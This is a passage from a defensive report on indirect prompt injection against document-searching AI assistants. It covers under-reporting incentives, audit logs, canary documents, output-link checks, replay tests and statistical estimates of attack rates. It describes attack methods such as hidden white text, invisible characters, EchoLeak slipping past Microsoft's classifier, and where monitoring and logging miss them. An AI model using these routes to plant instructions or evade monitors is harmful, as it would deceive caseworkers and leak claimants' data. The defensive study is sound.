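If C is $100,000 and E is $1 million (both invented figures), staying silent is cheaper whenever q, the chance of discovery, is below 10%. An attack that leaves few traces has a low q, so the detection problems in section 6 also weaken the incentive to report. In case B, q may be close to zero, because the 200 people who received wrong answers have no reason to suspect a common cause.

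Legal advice also discourages disclosure. Mondaq's article on reporting mandates recommends involving lawyers early so that the company assesses an incident within a "privileged internal investigation", whose contents opponents in a lawsuit usually can't obtain. This is sensible advice for the client and doesn't remove any duty to report, but the document explaining exactly how the assistant was misled may be the one the company most wants to keep private.

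Procurement could also discourage reporting. A supplier that admits its assistant leaked one agency's files may lose other agencies as customers, and an official who chose the product may have to defend the choice. Both motives are plausible, but none of the sources cited here documents a buyer or seller that failed to report an injection for these reasons.

Confidentiality can also lead to more reports. Information that organisations voluntarily send to CISA can be protected from public disclosure, which may make an office more willing to describe an embarrassing mistake. CISA can then warn others without naming the victim. In Mascellino's article, Chris Butera of CISA argues for sharing this way: "one organization's detection is another's protection". These reports add to the public record only if CISA also publishes a warning that mentions the technique.

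Researchers have the opposite incentives. Publishing a demonstration carries little liability and brings credit, conference talks and sometimes a bounty. Companies that sell defences also gain publicity, and they demonstrated several of the best-known attacks on Copilot. Suppose researchers demonstrate 50 exploits and publish 90% of them, while organisations notice 50 real incidents and publish 2%. The public record would contain 45 demonstrations and one incident, even though there were 50 of each.

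The same commercial motives can also encourage disclosure, which limits how far non-reporting can explain the lack of public incidents. A security company that traced the theft of a client's data to a planted document could use the case as a very good advertisement without naming the client. Incident responders regularly publish anonymous cases of other attacks. If each noticed incident independently had a 2% chance of becoming public, the chance that none would become public is about 49% for 35 incidents but only about 2% for 200. Incidents that share a cause of secrecy, such as classified work, would be less likely to surface than this suggests. Even so, a few dozen noticed attacks could more easily go unreported than several hundred.

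### How much silence is documented?

The best evidence that public bodies keep AI incidents quiet is the case in section 3, where CISA's acting director uploaded restricted documents to ChatGPT. Officials noticed and investigated the uploads, but the public learned of them from Politico. The case did not involve prompt injection.

SentinelOne has also evidently tested many more bots than it has written about (section 3). The unpublished results probably describe weaknesses rather than harm, but they mean that public sources contain only part of what testers know.

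Direct evidence that organisations conceal injections is much weaker. Gartner's survey in section 4 suggests that organisations face more prompt-based attacks than the public record shows, but its question was too broad to isolate planted instructions. No source cited here identifies an organisation that found a planted instruction had harmed it and then decided not to tell anyone. This could be because such cases were successfully concealed or because there were none to conceal.

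The legal limits are better established than the motives. The text of the reporting rules shows that they would not cover many versions of case B, and that most reports of case A would not automatically become public. The rules can't be used to work out how many organisations have been in either position.

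## What monitoring would reveal these attacks?

Organisations cannot report attacks they never detect, and most of the evidence exists only briefly. While an assistant prepares an answer, its software holds the question, the retrieved passages, the assembled prompt and the model's output. An organisation that saves these can check months later whether planted text changed the answer. Without these records, it has to rely on mailboxes and network logs, which often contain very little evidence.

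Besides saving everything, the organisation needs ways to pick out the few answers that deserve an investigation, because nobody can read a million of them.

### A minimum record for each answer

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office reports in March that an answer she received in January was wrong. The table lists what the office would need to have saved about that answer, and which stage from section 1 each item would help establish.

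| Saved item | What it shows | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| User, permissions and time | Whose data the assistant could reach, and who relied on the answer | Consequential |
| Question | Whether routine work brought up the passage | Retrieved |
| Identifier and content hash of each retrieved passage | Which text the model received, and whether it has changed since | Retrieved |
| Source and author of each passage | Who could have added the text | Planted |
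| Assembled prompt, model version and settings | Everything the model read, so that the office can rerun the question | Obeyed |
| Answer | Whether the output follows the planted text | Obeyed |
| Links, tool calls and their arguments | Whether data left the office or a file changed | Consequential |
| Filter scores and decisions | Which attempts the defences caught or nearly caught | Planted, noticed |

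The office should save the answer as the model wrote it, because a filter may remove a suspicious link before the caseworker sees the text, and that link could be the best evidence of an attempted attack. The office should also hash each passage separately, since a hash of the whole document changes after any edit, even one to a part the model never read. A hash can prove that a passage has changed but can't restore the old wording, so the office must also keep earlier versions of its documents.

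Records of filter decisions would also fill a gap in the public data. Most entries in the Agent Incident Registry don't include a safeguard outcome, and an organisation that doesn't log blocked attempts can't supply one.

### What Copilot's audit log contains

Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot can find part of this record in Microsoft Purview, the company's compliance software. According to Microsoft's list of audit fields, each entry records the user, the time, the application, the model, and every file, email or other item that Copilot opened. It also includes two attack flags, JailbreakDetected for a user's prompt and XPIADetected for an item in which Microsoft detected a "cross prompt injection attack", its name for indirect injection.

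A customer could use XPIADetected to count attempts in its own corpus. When Microsoft announced that its Defender security software would display both flags, it acknowledged that security teams had until then "lacked visibility" into such attempts. It also said that Copilot ignores injected instructions once it detects them, so the flag mostly marks attacks that failed. A value of "false" means only that the classifier found nothing. The email in EchoLeak, the best-documented attack on Copilot, got past Microsoft's classifier, so a flag based on that classifier would have read "false".

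The flag's coverage is also unclear. The Defender announcement describes it only for SharePoint files, but the list of audit fields applies it to any resource Copilot accessed, which would include email. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, whose sample entries date from 2023, doesn't list the flag. In one sample, an employee uses Copilot in Word and the list of accessed items is empty because the open document appears in a different field. XPIADetected is a property of accessed items, so an instruction planted in the open document might not be flagged.

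The log leaves out the text of the conversation (section 6). Microsoft says that, besides using eDiscovery, investigators can view prompts and responses in the activity explorer of Data Security Posture Management (DSPM) for AI. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says only that DSPM for AI "attempts to retrieve" the chat. None of these pages mentions a way for customers to see the assembled prompt, including the passages from their own files.

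In a post introducing a playbook for investigators, Microsoft (2026) calls the records "metadata-first". An investigator first checks who used the assistant and when, then what it opened, then any alerts. These checks could expose unusual file access, but they would reveal much less about a false summary of a claimant's income, because the right caseworker would have opened the right file at the right time. According to the trade news site TechInformed, the playbook also treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as unusual, but a single planted letter needn't cause any extra activity.

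Microsoft keeps Copilot audit entries for 180 days by default. A customer that searched on the day EchoLeak became public, 11 June 2025, could have found entries from as far back as mid-December 2024, just before Aim Labs built its attack. If a flaw stayed open for eight months, as CoSnitch did, Microsoft would have deleted the oldest entries before anyone knew to look for them.

### What developers capture by default

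An office that builds its own assistant chooses what activity to log. Many developers use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies which fields to record for model calls, document searches and tool calls. The conventions are still in development.

Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI does not record the operator's instructions, the user's question, the retrieved documents or the model's answer unless developers turn this on. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, shows that one line of code starts recording calls to OpenAI's models, but that capturing prompts and answers requires a separate setting. A developer could easily believe that the assistant has full logging when it records only model names, token counts and errors.

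| Item | Copilot audit log | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | No user field for model calls; conversation identifier if available |
| Question | Identifier only | Optional |
| Retrieved text | Identifiers of files and emails, no hash | Optional; at least an identifier and a relevance score |
| Source and author | Location, no author | Identifier of the data source, no author |
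| Assembled prompt | No | Optional |
| Model | Name and version | Name, and settings such as temperature |
| Answer | Identifier only | Optional |
| Tool calls | Names of plugins | Names; arguments and results optional |
| Filter decisions | Two flags | No dedicated field |

Even with the options switched on, software may shorten long messages to save space. This could remove a planted sentence near the end of a long prompt while leaving a record that looks complete. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of requests. A system that keeps one request in a hundred would have a 1% chance of recording the one answer that a particular letter changed. OpenTelemetry recommends that software that sends prompts to separate storage do so whether or not the request is sampled, which suits monitoring for these attacks well.

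None of these records covers tools that the organisation hasn't approved. In guidance from March, Microsoft (2026) works through a scenario in which an indirect injection arrives through such a tool. If a caseworker pastes a letter into her own chatbot account, the office's log of its official assistant won't include the exchange.

### Recording who supplied a document

Neither set of fields includes the author of a passage, which an investigator would want to know soon after finding planted text. In RAGShield, Patil's proposed defence, each document enters the corpus with a record of its content hash, source, level of trust, signing key and time of signing, and a digital signature over the main fields. The search also multiplies the similarity between a question and a document by τ^α, where τ represents the level of trust, from 1.0 for sources such as the Federal Register down to 0.1 for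 unsigned material, and α controls how much trust matters.

This would work better for the office's manuals than for its claims. A claimant's letter would presumably belong in one of the two lowest tiers. With α at 1, a letter with a τ of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.27, while a staff manual with a τ of 0.8 and a similarity of only 0.5 scores 0.40. Patil also sets a minimum τ of 0.6 for financial questions, which, if applied strictly, would stop the assistant from reading payslips to answer a question about income.

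Patil's small test on 500 passages (section 6) used 63 attack documents and 200 questions. Without a defence, 8% to 13% of the attacks in the main test succeeded. Checks on the documents' content stopped all of them even without provenance records, so the full system's success doesn't show that the records added protection. Used alone, the records made no difference against insiders who had a valid signing key. Patil also simulated the signatures with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a signature, so in a real system anyone who could check signatures could also forge them.

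In a further test, an insider replaced 20 existing documents with versions in which one number had changed, and 17.5% of these attacks succeeded. The content checks examine only new documents and treat the existing corpus as reliable. They were also less effective when the corpus was already contaminated. When 5% of the documents were poisoned at the start, 5.7% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% or more were poisoned, about 13% did. An office that adopted the system today would start with thousands of unchecked documents.

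The stored hashes that Patil suggests would reveal later edits, though somebody would still have to decide whether each edit was legitimate. Patil estimates that the records would take about 384 bytes per document and one kilobyte per answer, so a million answers would need only about a gigabyte. Getting documents signed would be harder because, as he acknowledges, most government documents have no signing system.

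### Scanning documents at entry, and again later

The office would scan each new letter by extracting its text exactly as the search software does, because a check of the visible page would miss white type. It would look for known injection phrases and for characters that don't display. It could also convert each page to an image, run text recognition on it, and compare the result with the extracted text. Any sentence that appears only in the extracted text is probably invisible to people. A person should review suspicious letters, since the office can't refuse a claim over odd formatting.

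Patil proposes a numerical version of this check. Software strips out hidden content and measures how much shorter the text has become:

δ = 1 − (length after stripping / original length)

Patil's system flags a document if δ exceeds 5% and blocks it above 20%. But δ is a share of the whole text, so a hidden sentence of 100 characters in a letter of 3,000 gives about 3.3% and passes. A count of hidden characters would catch it. The version Patil tested also strips only zero-width characters, so it would not remove white text.

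When someone learns of a new kind of planted text, the office rescans its current documents, and any earlier versions it kept, for the new pattern. It then looks up each match in the log of retrieved passages to find which answers to check. A match that was never retrieved was an attempt that got no further. In June 2025, a company with such a log could have searched for EchoLeak by looking for very long emails with repeated instructions under office headings, then checking whether Copilot had retrieved them.

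This monitoring depends on a supply of new attack patterns, and vendors see more of them than any single customer does. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four ways Google finds new attacks on the assistant in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Google's own specialists attack the products, and so does automated software that generates and refines malicious text. Outside researchers report flaws for rewards, and staff follow publicly disclosed attacks in the press and on social media.

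Google's teams reproduce each new attack, check for duplicates, catalogue it by technique and effect, and assign someone to fix it. A program called Simula then generates variants of the attack. Google trains its defences on some of these variants and keeps others out of training for a fair test. Finally, it runs simulated attacks against its products with and without the improved defence and compares the results.

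This process should be good at finding attacks that would work. None of the four sources is a search of customers' documents or traffic for past attacks. Google may well do that too, but Gavish doesn't describe it. He also doesn't give a count of real attacks or a success rate from the simulations.

### Classifiers on retrieved text

Scanning at entry misses anything that doesn't pass through the office's intake, such as a web page the assistant reads during a conversation. A classifier can check text after the search retrieves it and before it enters the prompt. It gives each retrieved passage a score, and the software removes passages above a threshold, labels them as suspicious or lets them through. The office should log the score in every case. It could then lower the threshold after a new disclosure and find passages that had scored just below the old one.

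The more passages an answer uses, the more likely it is to trigger a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless passage in a thousand and each answer uses five passages, about one answer in 200 gets a false alarm (1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%). The rate might be higher for benefits letters because they contain many ordinary instructions.

A classifier also relies on a text's wording, which an attacker can change. *AttriGuard* (2026) argues that an injection is defined by what it causes the system to do next, not by how it is phrased. The three methods below look for these effects, so they can work even if the planted text reads like ordinary correspondence.

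### Canary documents

A canary document is a decoy with a unique marker. The benefits office might create a file for a fictional claimant, with an invented name and reference number. It would record where it put the file, keep the file out of real casework, and watch for the name or number in the system's answers, tool calls and outgoing requests, and in data for sale online. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to use the number, one appearance outside the office would be strong evidence of a leak.

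The choice of marker affects which leaks monitoring can reveal. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests for leaks from examples placed in a model's prompt, uses random strings of letters and digits, rare words and false facts. A random string is unmistakable, but a model may leave it out of a summary. A false fact is more likely to survive rewording, though it could mislead an employee who reads it.

Older decoy documents contact the owner's server when somebody opens them. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) point out that this fails if the thief works offline or an AI service strips active content from uploaded files. They instead hide an identifier in the text itself, using unusual spaces, invisible characters, lookalike letters or the choice of words. The identifier survived ordinary copying and cleaning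 in all their tests. A version that combined word choice with other marks survived 97% of deliberate attempts to alter it, though a poor combination of methods survived none.

Their system raises an alert only when somebody uploads the document to an AI service that checks for such identifiers. A thief who reads the data on a private server would not trigger it. The office's own entry scan, described above, would also flag some of the marks as a possible attack or delete them, because they use invisible characters.

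*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that puts markers in every retrieved passage just before it enters the prompt. Software watches the answer as the model writes it and stops the output if a marker appears. An attacker might tell the model to leave out the markers, so a parallel run asks the model to produce one. If it doesn't, something in the conversation is probably interfering. The design targets users who try to copy the corpus through their own questions and does not cover attackers who tamper with the documents. It might still catch planted text that makes the model copy whole passages into a link, but it could miss a reworded leak.

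Decoys are hard to place. EchoLeak took material that Copilot had already retrieved, so it would have taken a decoy only if the employee's question or the attacker's instructions had led Copilot to retrieve it. A decoy about a popular subject would be retrieved often, but it would also turn up in genuine answers, and caseworkers would ask about a claimant who doesn't exist. A decoy about an obscure subject avoids this problem but is rarely in the prompt during an attack. If a decoy has a 10% chance of being in any one theft, the office has about an 88% chance of at least one alarm after 20 independent thefts (1 − 0.9²⁰), but a 90% chance of missing any single theft. Decoys also don't detect false answers.

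### Checks on outgoing links and requests

To detect data theft, the office can check what the assistant sends out. Before displaying an answer, the software finds every web address in it, including those in images, in unusual notations and in any files the assistant has created. It compares each address with a list of approved sites. It also checks whether the address contains text from the retrieved passages or an unusually long string of characters, and whether it came from the user, a document or the model. The software removes addresses that fail from the answer but should keep them in the log. It should check and log tool calls too, so that the office can see when an assistant emails somebody the caseworker never mentioned.

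Gavish says Google's fixed-rule defences include cleaning web addresses, asking users to confirm actions, and limiting which tools can follow one another. When a new attack appears, staff can change these rules through a configuration file, which is faster than retraining a model.

EchoLeak showed that one insecure service on a list of approved sites can make the whole list unsafe, so the vendor would also have to log the requests that its own services make.

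### Replaying an answer without the suspect passage

A false answer may leave nothing outside the prompt and the reply. If the office saved both, it can test whether a particular passage caused the error:

1. Load the saved prompt into the same version of the model with the same settings, and disconnect all tools so that the test can't send another email.
2. Run the prompt several times to learn how often the wrong answer appears.
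3. Remove the suspect text and leave everything else as it was.
4. Run this version the same number of times.
5. Compare how often the wrong answer appears in each set.

If the office can see the probabilities the model gives to its words, it can measure the effect more precisely. With y as the original answer, C as the full prompt and d as the suspect text, the influence of d is

I(d) = log P(y | C) − log P(y | C without d)

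A large positive value means that the text made the answer much more likely. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses this kind of removal test while an assistant is running, and intervenes only when it finds outside text overriding what the user wanted. According to *AgentSentry* (2026), AttriGuard tests each tool call by rerunning the agent while limiting how much outside content can control it.

These tests suit tool calls better than answers. If a caseworker asks for a summary and the assistant sends an email, something other than her request must have prompted it. But an answer is supposed to depend on the retrieved text, so removing a genuine payslip changes the answer about a claimant's income just as removing an attack does. The investigator should therefore remove only the hidden sentence from the letter. If the assistant then stops describing the evidence as complete, the sentence caused the error,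 though a replay can't show why somebody wrote it.

Removing one passage can also miss an attack that uses several. EchoLeak's email repeated its instructions in many passages, and PoisonedRAG used five false texts per question. If the other malicious passages are still in the prompt, the wrong answer stays the same and the removed passage appears harmless. Removing everything from the same source first is safer.

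A handful of runs can easily miss the effect (section 6). If the model follows the suspect text one time in five, twenty runs with that text give about a 99% chance of seeing the effect at least once, but if it does so only one time in twenty, the office needs 59 runs for a 95% chance. OpenTelemetry has a field for the seed, a number that makes a model more likely to repeat its earlier output, and saving it could reduce the work. The office can't do these runs once the vendor has withdrawn the old model.

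### Ten attacks in a million answers

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Let b be the share of answers affected by an injection, s the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of unaffected answers that it flags by mistake. Precision, here the share of alarms that are real, is

precision = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose an organisation's assistants give 1,000,000 answers in a year, of which 10 involve an injection. A detector with sensitivity s = 95% and false-positive rate f = 0.5% would catch 9.5 of the injections on average and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in 530 would be a real attack, a precision of 0.19%. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need more than 400 hours to find nine or ten attacks, and might well stop reading carefully after the first few hundred false alarms.

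The number of alarms would not reveal the attacks either. Chance alone would move the yearly total up or down by about 70, so an organisation with 10 attacks would have about the same total as one with none.

A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose it keeps 80% of the true alarms and only 0.1% of the false ones. That leaves 7.6 true alarms and 5 false ones, which raises precision to about 60%, but the organisation now misses 2.4 of the 10 attacks instead of 0.5.

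| | Injections found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.19% |
| With an independent second signal | 7.6 | 5 | 60% |
| With a second signal that shares many of the first one's mistakes | 7.6 | 250 | 3% |

The last row assumes that the second signal keeps 5% of the false alarms. This could easily happen with two text classifiers trained on similar examples, since a security newsletter that quotes an attack might trigger both. A classifier on incoming text and a check on outgoing links use different evidence, so their mistakes should overlap less. Replay could be the second signal for false answers, which produce no links. With 20 runs of each version, replaying 5,000 flagged answers takes 200,000 model runs, while replaying all one million answers would take 40 million.

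All these rates are invented for the example. An organisation could estimate s for its own detector by planting harmless test instructions, and f by reviewing a sample of alarms. Because b is so small, f matters more than s. Halving the false alarms would almost double the precision, while raising s from 95% to 100% would barely change it.

### Keeping the record without creating a new danger

A complete log of the benefits office's assistant would contain payslips, addresses, medical letters and every question its caseworkers asked. OpenTelemetry leaves such content out by default because it takes up a lot of storage, regulations may restrict it, and the engineers who maintain the software shouldn't necessarily see users' data. Someone who stole the log could get the contents of thousands of claims at once, including documents that no single caseworker was allowed to open.

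If the security team uses an AI assistant to summarise suspicious prompts from the log, the attacker's instructions in those prompts could manipulate that assistant too. The team should give it no tools and treat its summaries with some suspicion.

GDPR also bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, so possible future use is a weak justification for storing every prompt indefinitely. Managers can also use a log of questions to see how quickly each caseworker works and what she doesn't know. In Germany, for example, works councils, which represent employees, have a say in introducing technology that can monitor staff. Public bodies may also have to search stored prompts when somebody requests their records.

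The office can reduce these risks and still keep most of the evidence. It already stores the documents, so the log can hold identifiers and hashes instead of second copies. If the office keeps old versions of the documents and its prompt template, it can rebuild the assembled prompt. Short or predictable text needs a keyed hash, which combines the text with a secret, because a thief could work out an income from an ordinary hash by trying every plausible figure until one matched.

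The office can also keep some parts of the record longer than others. It might keep identifiers, hashes and filter scores for two years, because they reveal less and take up little space. It might delete the full questions and answers after 30 days unless one of the methods above raised an alarm. Thirty days would have been too short for EchoLeak, which became public about five months after its discovery.

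Sealed storage is a better compromise for assistants that handle sensitive work. The software encrypts the full record and sends it to a separate store, and two people from different departments must agree to open an entry. The store logs each opening and deletes entries after, say, a year. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for sensitive content in live systems because it allows separate access controls, but its conventions still lack a common way to link a log entry to the stored text. The office's developers would have to build and test that link themselves before they need it.

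## How could the true rate be estimated?

Good logs show one organisation what happened to its own assistant. A rate for all organisations needs figures from many of them, including those that never noticed anything. For this purpose it helps to rewrite the formula from section 1 so that it starts from the number of assistants. The expected number of public reports in a year is

R = A × m × o × c × n × p

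where A is the number of assistants and m is the average number of planted instructions that each one retrieves in a year. The other factors are the same as before: the shares obeyed (o), consequential (c), noticed (n) and reported (p).

Researchers have measured only o directly, and their results range from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the text, the task and the model. Nobody has published a count of RAG assistants, so A is a guess even for the US government. The web scans are a poor guide to m because they did not cover private files. There are only indirect hints about c, n and p, such as Gartner's survey.

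Each share must be measured among the cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose half of 1,000 assistants each retrieve 200 planted instructions a year and obey 2% of them, while the other half retrieve none and would obey none if they did. The averages across all assistants are 100 instructions and 1%. Multiplying these by 1,000 assistants gives 1,000 obeyed instructions a year, but the true number is 2,000. Real estimates could easily contain this error, since attackers have most reason to target the assistants that are easiest to exploit.

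### Two worlds that look alike from outside

Two hypothetical worlds have 1,000 assistants each. In both, assistants obey 1% of the planted instructions they retrieve, and 5% of the obeyed instructions do harm. Someone notices 10% of the harmful events, and 10% of the noticed ones become public. The worlds differ only in m, which is 100 a year in the heavily attacked world and one a year in the lightly attacked one.

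| Events in a year | Heavily attacked | Lightly attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Obeyed | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmful | 50 | 0.5 |
| Noticed | 5 | 0.05 |
| Publicly reported | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Chance of no public report | 61% | 99.5% |

The last row assumes that events are independent, so the chance of no report is e^(−R). A year without a report is only about 1.6 times as likely in the lightly attacked world as in the other. If the two worlds seemed equally likely at first, one such year raises the probability of the lightly attacked one to 62%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about six such years, if nothing else changed.

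A single confirmed report would be much more informative. Exactly one report in a year is about 61 times as likely in the heavily attacked world, so the two unidentified cases in the Agent Incident Registry (section 2) are worth checking.

If people notice 80% of harmful events and publish 80% of those, the expected number of reports rises to 32 in the heavily attacked world and 0.32 in the lightly attacked one. A year with no reports still has a 73% chance in the lightly attacked world, but only about a one in 80 trillion chance in the heavily attacked one. Odds that extreme are not credible, because they depend on the 80% being right and on cases staying secret independently of one another, but the absence of reports would still be decisive for practical purposes. Much lower shares would also be enough. If organisations noticed a quarter of harmful events and published a quarter of those,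 a year without a report would be about 22 times as likely in the lightly attacked world.

### What can zero incidents rule out?

Surgeons have a similar problem when they report a series of operations with no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of what is often called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, where n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

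The same rule works for assistants. If an assistant has a chance x of a harmful incident in a year, the chance of seeing no incident in Y assistant-years is (1 − x)^Y. This falls to 5% when x is about 3/Y, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 200 assistant-years without an incident give a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% a year.

That assumes someone would have noticed every incident. If people notice only a share n, the data limit n × x instead of x, and the bound becomes

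x < 3 / (Y × n)

If n is one tenth, the same 200 assistant-years show only that the rate is below 15%, because they provide no more information than 20 assistant-years of perfect observation. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the same two limits for a proofreader who has found no typing errors: 1.5% after 200 pages and 15% after 20.

In the heavily attacked world above, 50 harmful events a year among 1,000 assistants is a rate of 5%. A bound of 1.5% would rule that world out, but a bound of 15% would not. The corrected bound depends heavily on n, which nobody has measured. It would be 3% if people noticed half of all incidents and 75% if they noticed one in fifty.

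Even a correct bound applies only to assistants and attackers like those observed. Two hundred customers of the same product should not be counted as 200 independent trials, because one change by the vendor can expose them all at once.

### Why can't we compare the incident lists?

Researchers could try to estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two incident lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking a first catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If one list has a entries, the other has b, and s incidents appear on both, the estimated total is a × b / s. For example, lists of 60 and 40 incidents with 20 in common would give an estimate of 120. The two lists contain 80 different incidents, so about 40 would be missing from both.

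The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, the press covers 100 of them, and both lists draw only on the press. If one list includes 60 of the 100 and the other independently includes 40, we should expect about 24 to be on both. The formula then gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which is the number of incidents the press covered and leaves out the other 900.

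Real lists have this problem. According to Kumar and colleagues, the MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels records from the AI Incident Database, so every incident in the tracker should also be in the database. They searched incident databases, among other sources, to build their own registry, and they warn that the duplicates they merged can't be used to work out how many events were never disclosed or never found. Lists can also overlap too little. The same event rarely appears in both a vulnerability database and a collection of news stories, which would make the formula's total far too high. Statisticians can model some of these links if they have three or more lists, but no model can account for incidents that had no chance of entering any list.

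The formula gives no estimate at all for retrieval attacks, because none of the lists discussed here includes a confirmed case with a victim, and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero.

### Four ways to get better data

| Design | What it could measure | Denominator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of randomly chosen assistants | Planted instructions retrieved, obeyed and harmful | Assistants audited | No complete list to choose from; refusals |
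| Searches of stored logs | Planted instructions retrieved and obeyed | Answers searched | Missing or expired records |
| Harmless test instructions | Shares retrieved, obeyed and noticed | Tests planted | Tests may differ from real attacks |
| Published filter counts | Planted instructions detected | Passages scanned | Attacks that pass the filter |

Random audits would help most, and they needn't be large if auditors look for attempts as well as harm. If auditors examined ten randomly chosen assistants out of the 1,000 for a full year and found half of the planted instructions those assistants retrieved, they would expect to find about 500 in the heavily attacked world and five in the lightly attacked one. That would be far better evidence than a year without public reports about any of the 1,000. Attackers may concentrate on a few targets, so a real audit would need more than ten assistants.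 It would also have to check how many of the instructions the assistants obeyed and whether anyone was harmed.

Choosing systems at random requires a list of them. The US federal AI inventory is the closest available, but it doesn't identify RAG systems (section 3). Auditors would first have to ask agencies which entries search documents and how many separate systems each entry covers. Companies have no such inventory, and those that volunteer for an audit probably keep better logs than those that refuse. A public auditor such as GAO could avoid some of this selection bias, because agencies can't easily refuse an audit.

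Log searches use evidence that some organisations already have. If a search would catch every injection and finds none in one million saved answers, the rate is below about three per million. If it would catch only a tenth of them, the bound rises to about 30 per million, which is too high to rule out the ten attacks per million in section 8's example.

Testers can measure the detection rate, instead of guessing it, by planting harmless instructions. At the benefits office, they could add a letter to a fictional claimant's file containing a hidden instruction to include a particular harmless phrase in any summary. They would record whether the search retrieved the letter, whether the model followed the instruction, whether a filter flagged it, and whether a caseworker who noticed the phrase told the security team. Managers would have to approve the test, but caseworkers shouldn't know about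 it in advance.

Suppose the office plants 50 such instructions and notices 40. The estimate of n is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. If the office cautiously uses the lower figure, 200 assistant-years without an incident would put the rate below about 2.2%. The estimate is valid only if the tests are about as hard to notice as real attacks. An office that plants obvious commands to ignore previous instructions will overestimate its chance of noticing an email like EchoLeak's, and a false summary may be harder to spot than an odd phrase. MITRE plans to publicly release tools for this work. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the code, which imitates attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

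Vendors could supply the most data with the least extra work, since their filters already scan retrieved text for many customers. A count of flagged passages is useful only if the vendor also reports the number scanned and the filter's precision and recall. If a vendor flagged 20,000 of 10 billion passages, with a precision of 30% and a recall of 50%, the correction from section 4 gives 12,000 planted instructions, or 1.2 per million passages. If the recall were 1%, the rate would be 60 per million.

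Lambros and Wilson had to make an assumption of this kind. They had no direct measurement of recall on the AIAAIC records for 16 of their 20 categories, so their model started from a value of roughly 1% and corrected the counts upwards. They acknowledge this, and their intervals are wide because of it. A vendor can avoid the problem by testing its filter on known attacks, though it would have to repeat the test after every update, because the extra detections from a better filter would otherwise look like a rise in attacks.

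### Confidential reporting in aviation

Organisations may also tell a trusted outsider about incidents they would never publish. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says that United Airlines had an incident in October 1974 that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later, but shared it only internally. The FAA later asked NASA to collect reports because, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, NASA had no regulatory or enforcement authority.

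Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report to ASRS. If someone reports a violation within 10 days, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and they had no other violation in the previous five years. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. When staff analyse a report further, they may phone the person who filed it for details, and they remove anything that could identify the people involved before adding the record to a public database.

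By the end of 2023, NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert, a representative of Los Angeles airport promised to repaint and enlarge an X that could be hard to see in bad weather. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* argues that there is "no substitute for knowing why a system failed". A similar scheme for AI assistants could collect details that databases lack, such as how a planted sentence passed the filters and what made a caseworker suspicious. After a near miss at one office, other offices could search for the same pattern.

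The number of ASRS reports depends on how often things go wrong, but also on how much people fly, how many know about the scheme and how much they want its protection. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, which does not mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and fewer than 20% enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

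Two features of ASRS would be hard to copy. NASA does not process reports that contain information about crimes, and forwards them to the FAA and the Department of Justice. Planting an instruction to steal data is likely to be a crime, so a scheme with the same rule would turn away the cases it was set up to collect. It would have to exclude only crimes committed by the person reporting. Protection from penalties is also easier to offer in aviation, where the FAA controls the penalties that pilots fear most. An organisation whose assistant leaked data may fear customers' lawsuits and action by several regulators, and no single agency can protect it from all of these.

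### The schemes that exist for AI

MITRE's sharing scheme is the most developed. It launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024, after working with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a community of trusted contributors who submit and receive anonymised data on real incidents, in a format based on an existing cybersecurity standard. The format can cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. By May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter could cite more than 20 new case studies in ATLAS and a first "rapid response" report on emerging incidents. They don't mention the sharing scheme or say how many reports it has received, so outsiders can't tell how much organisations use it.

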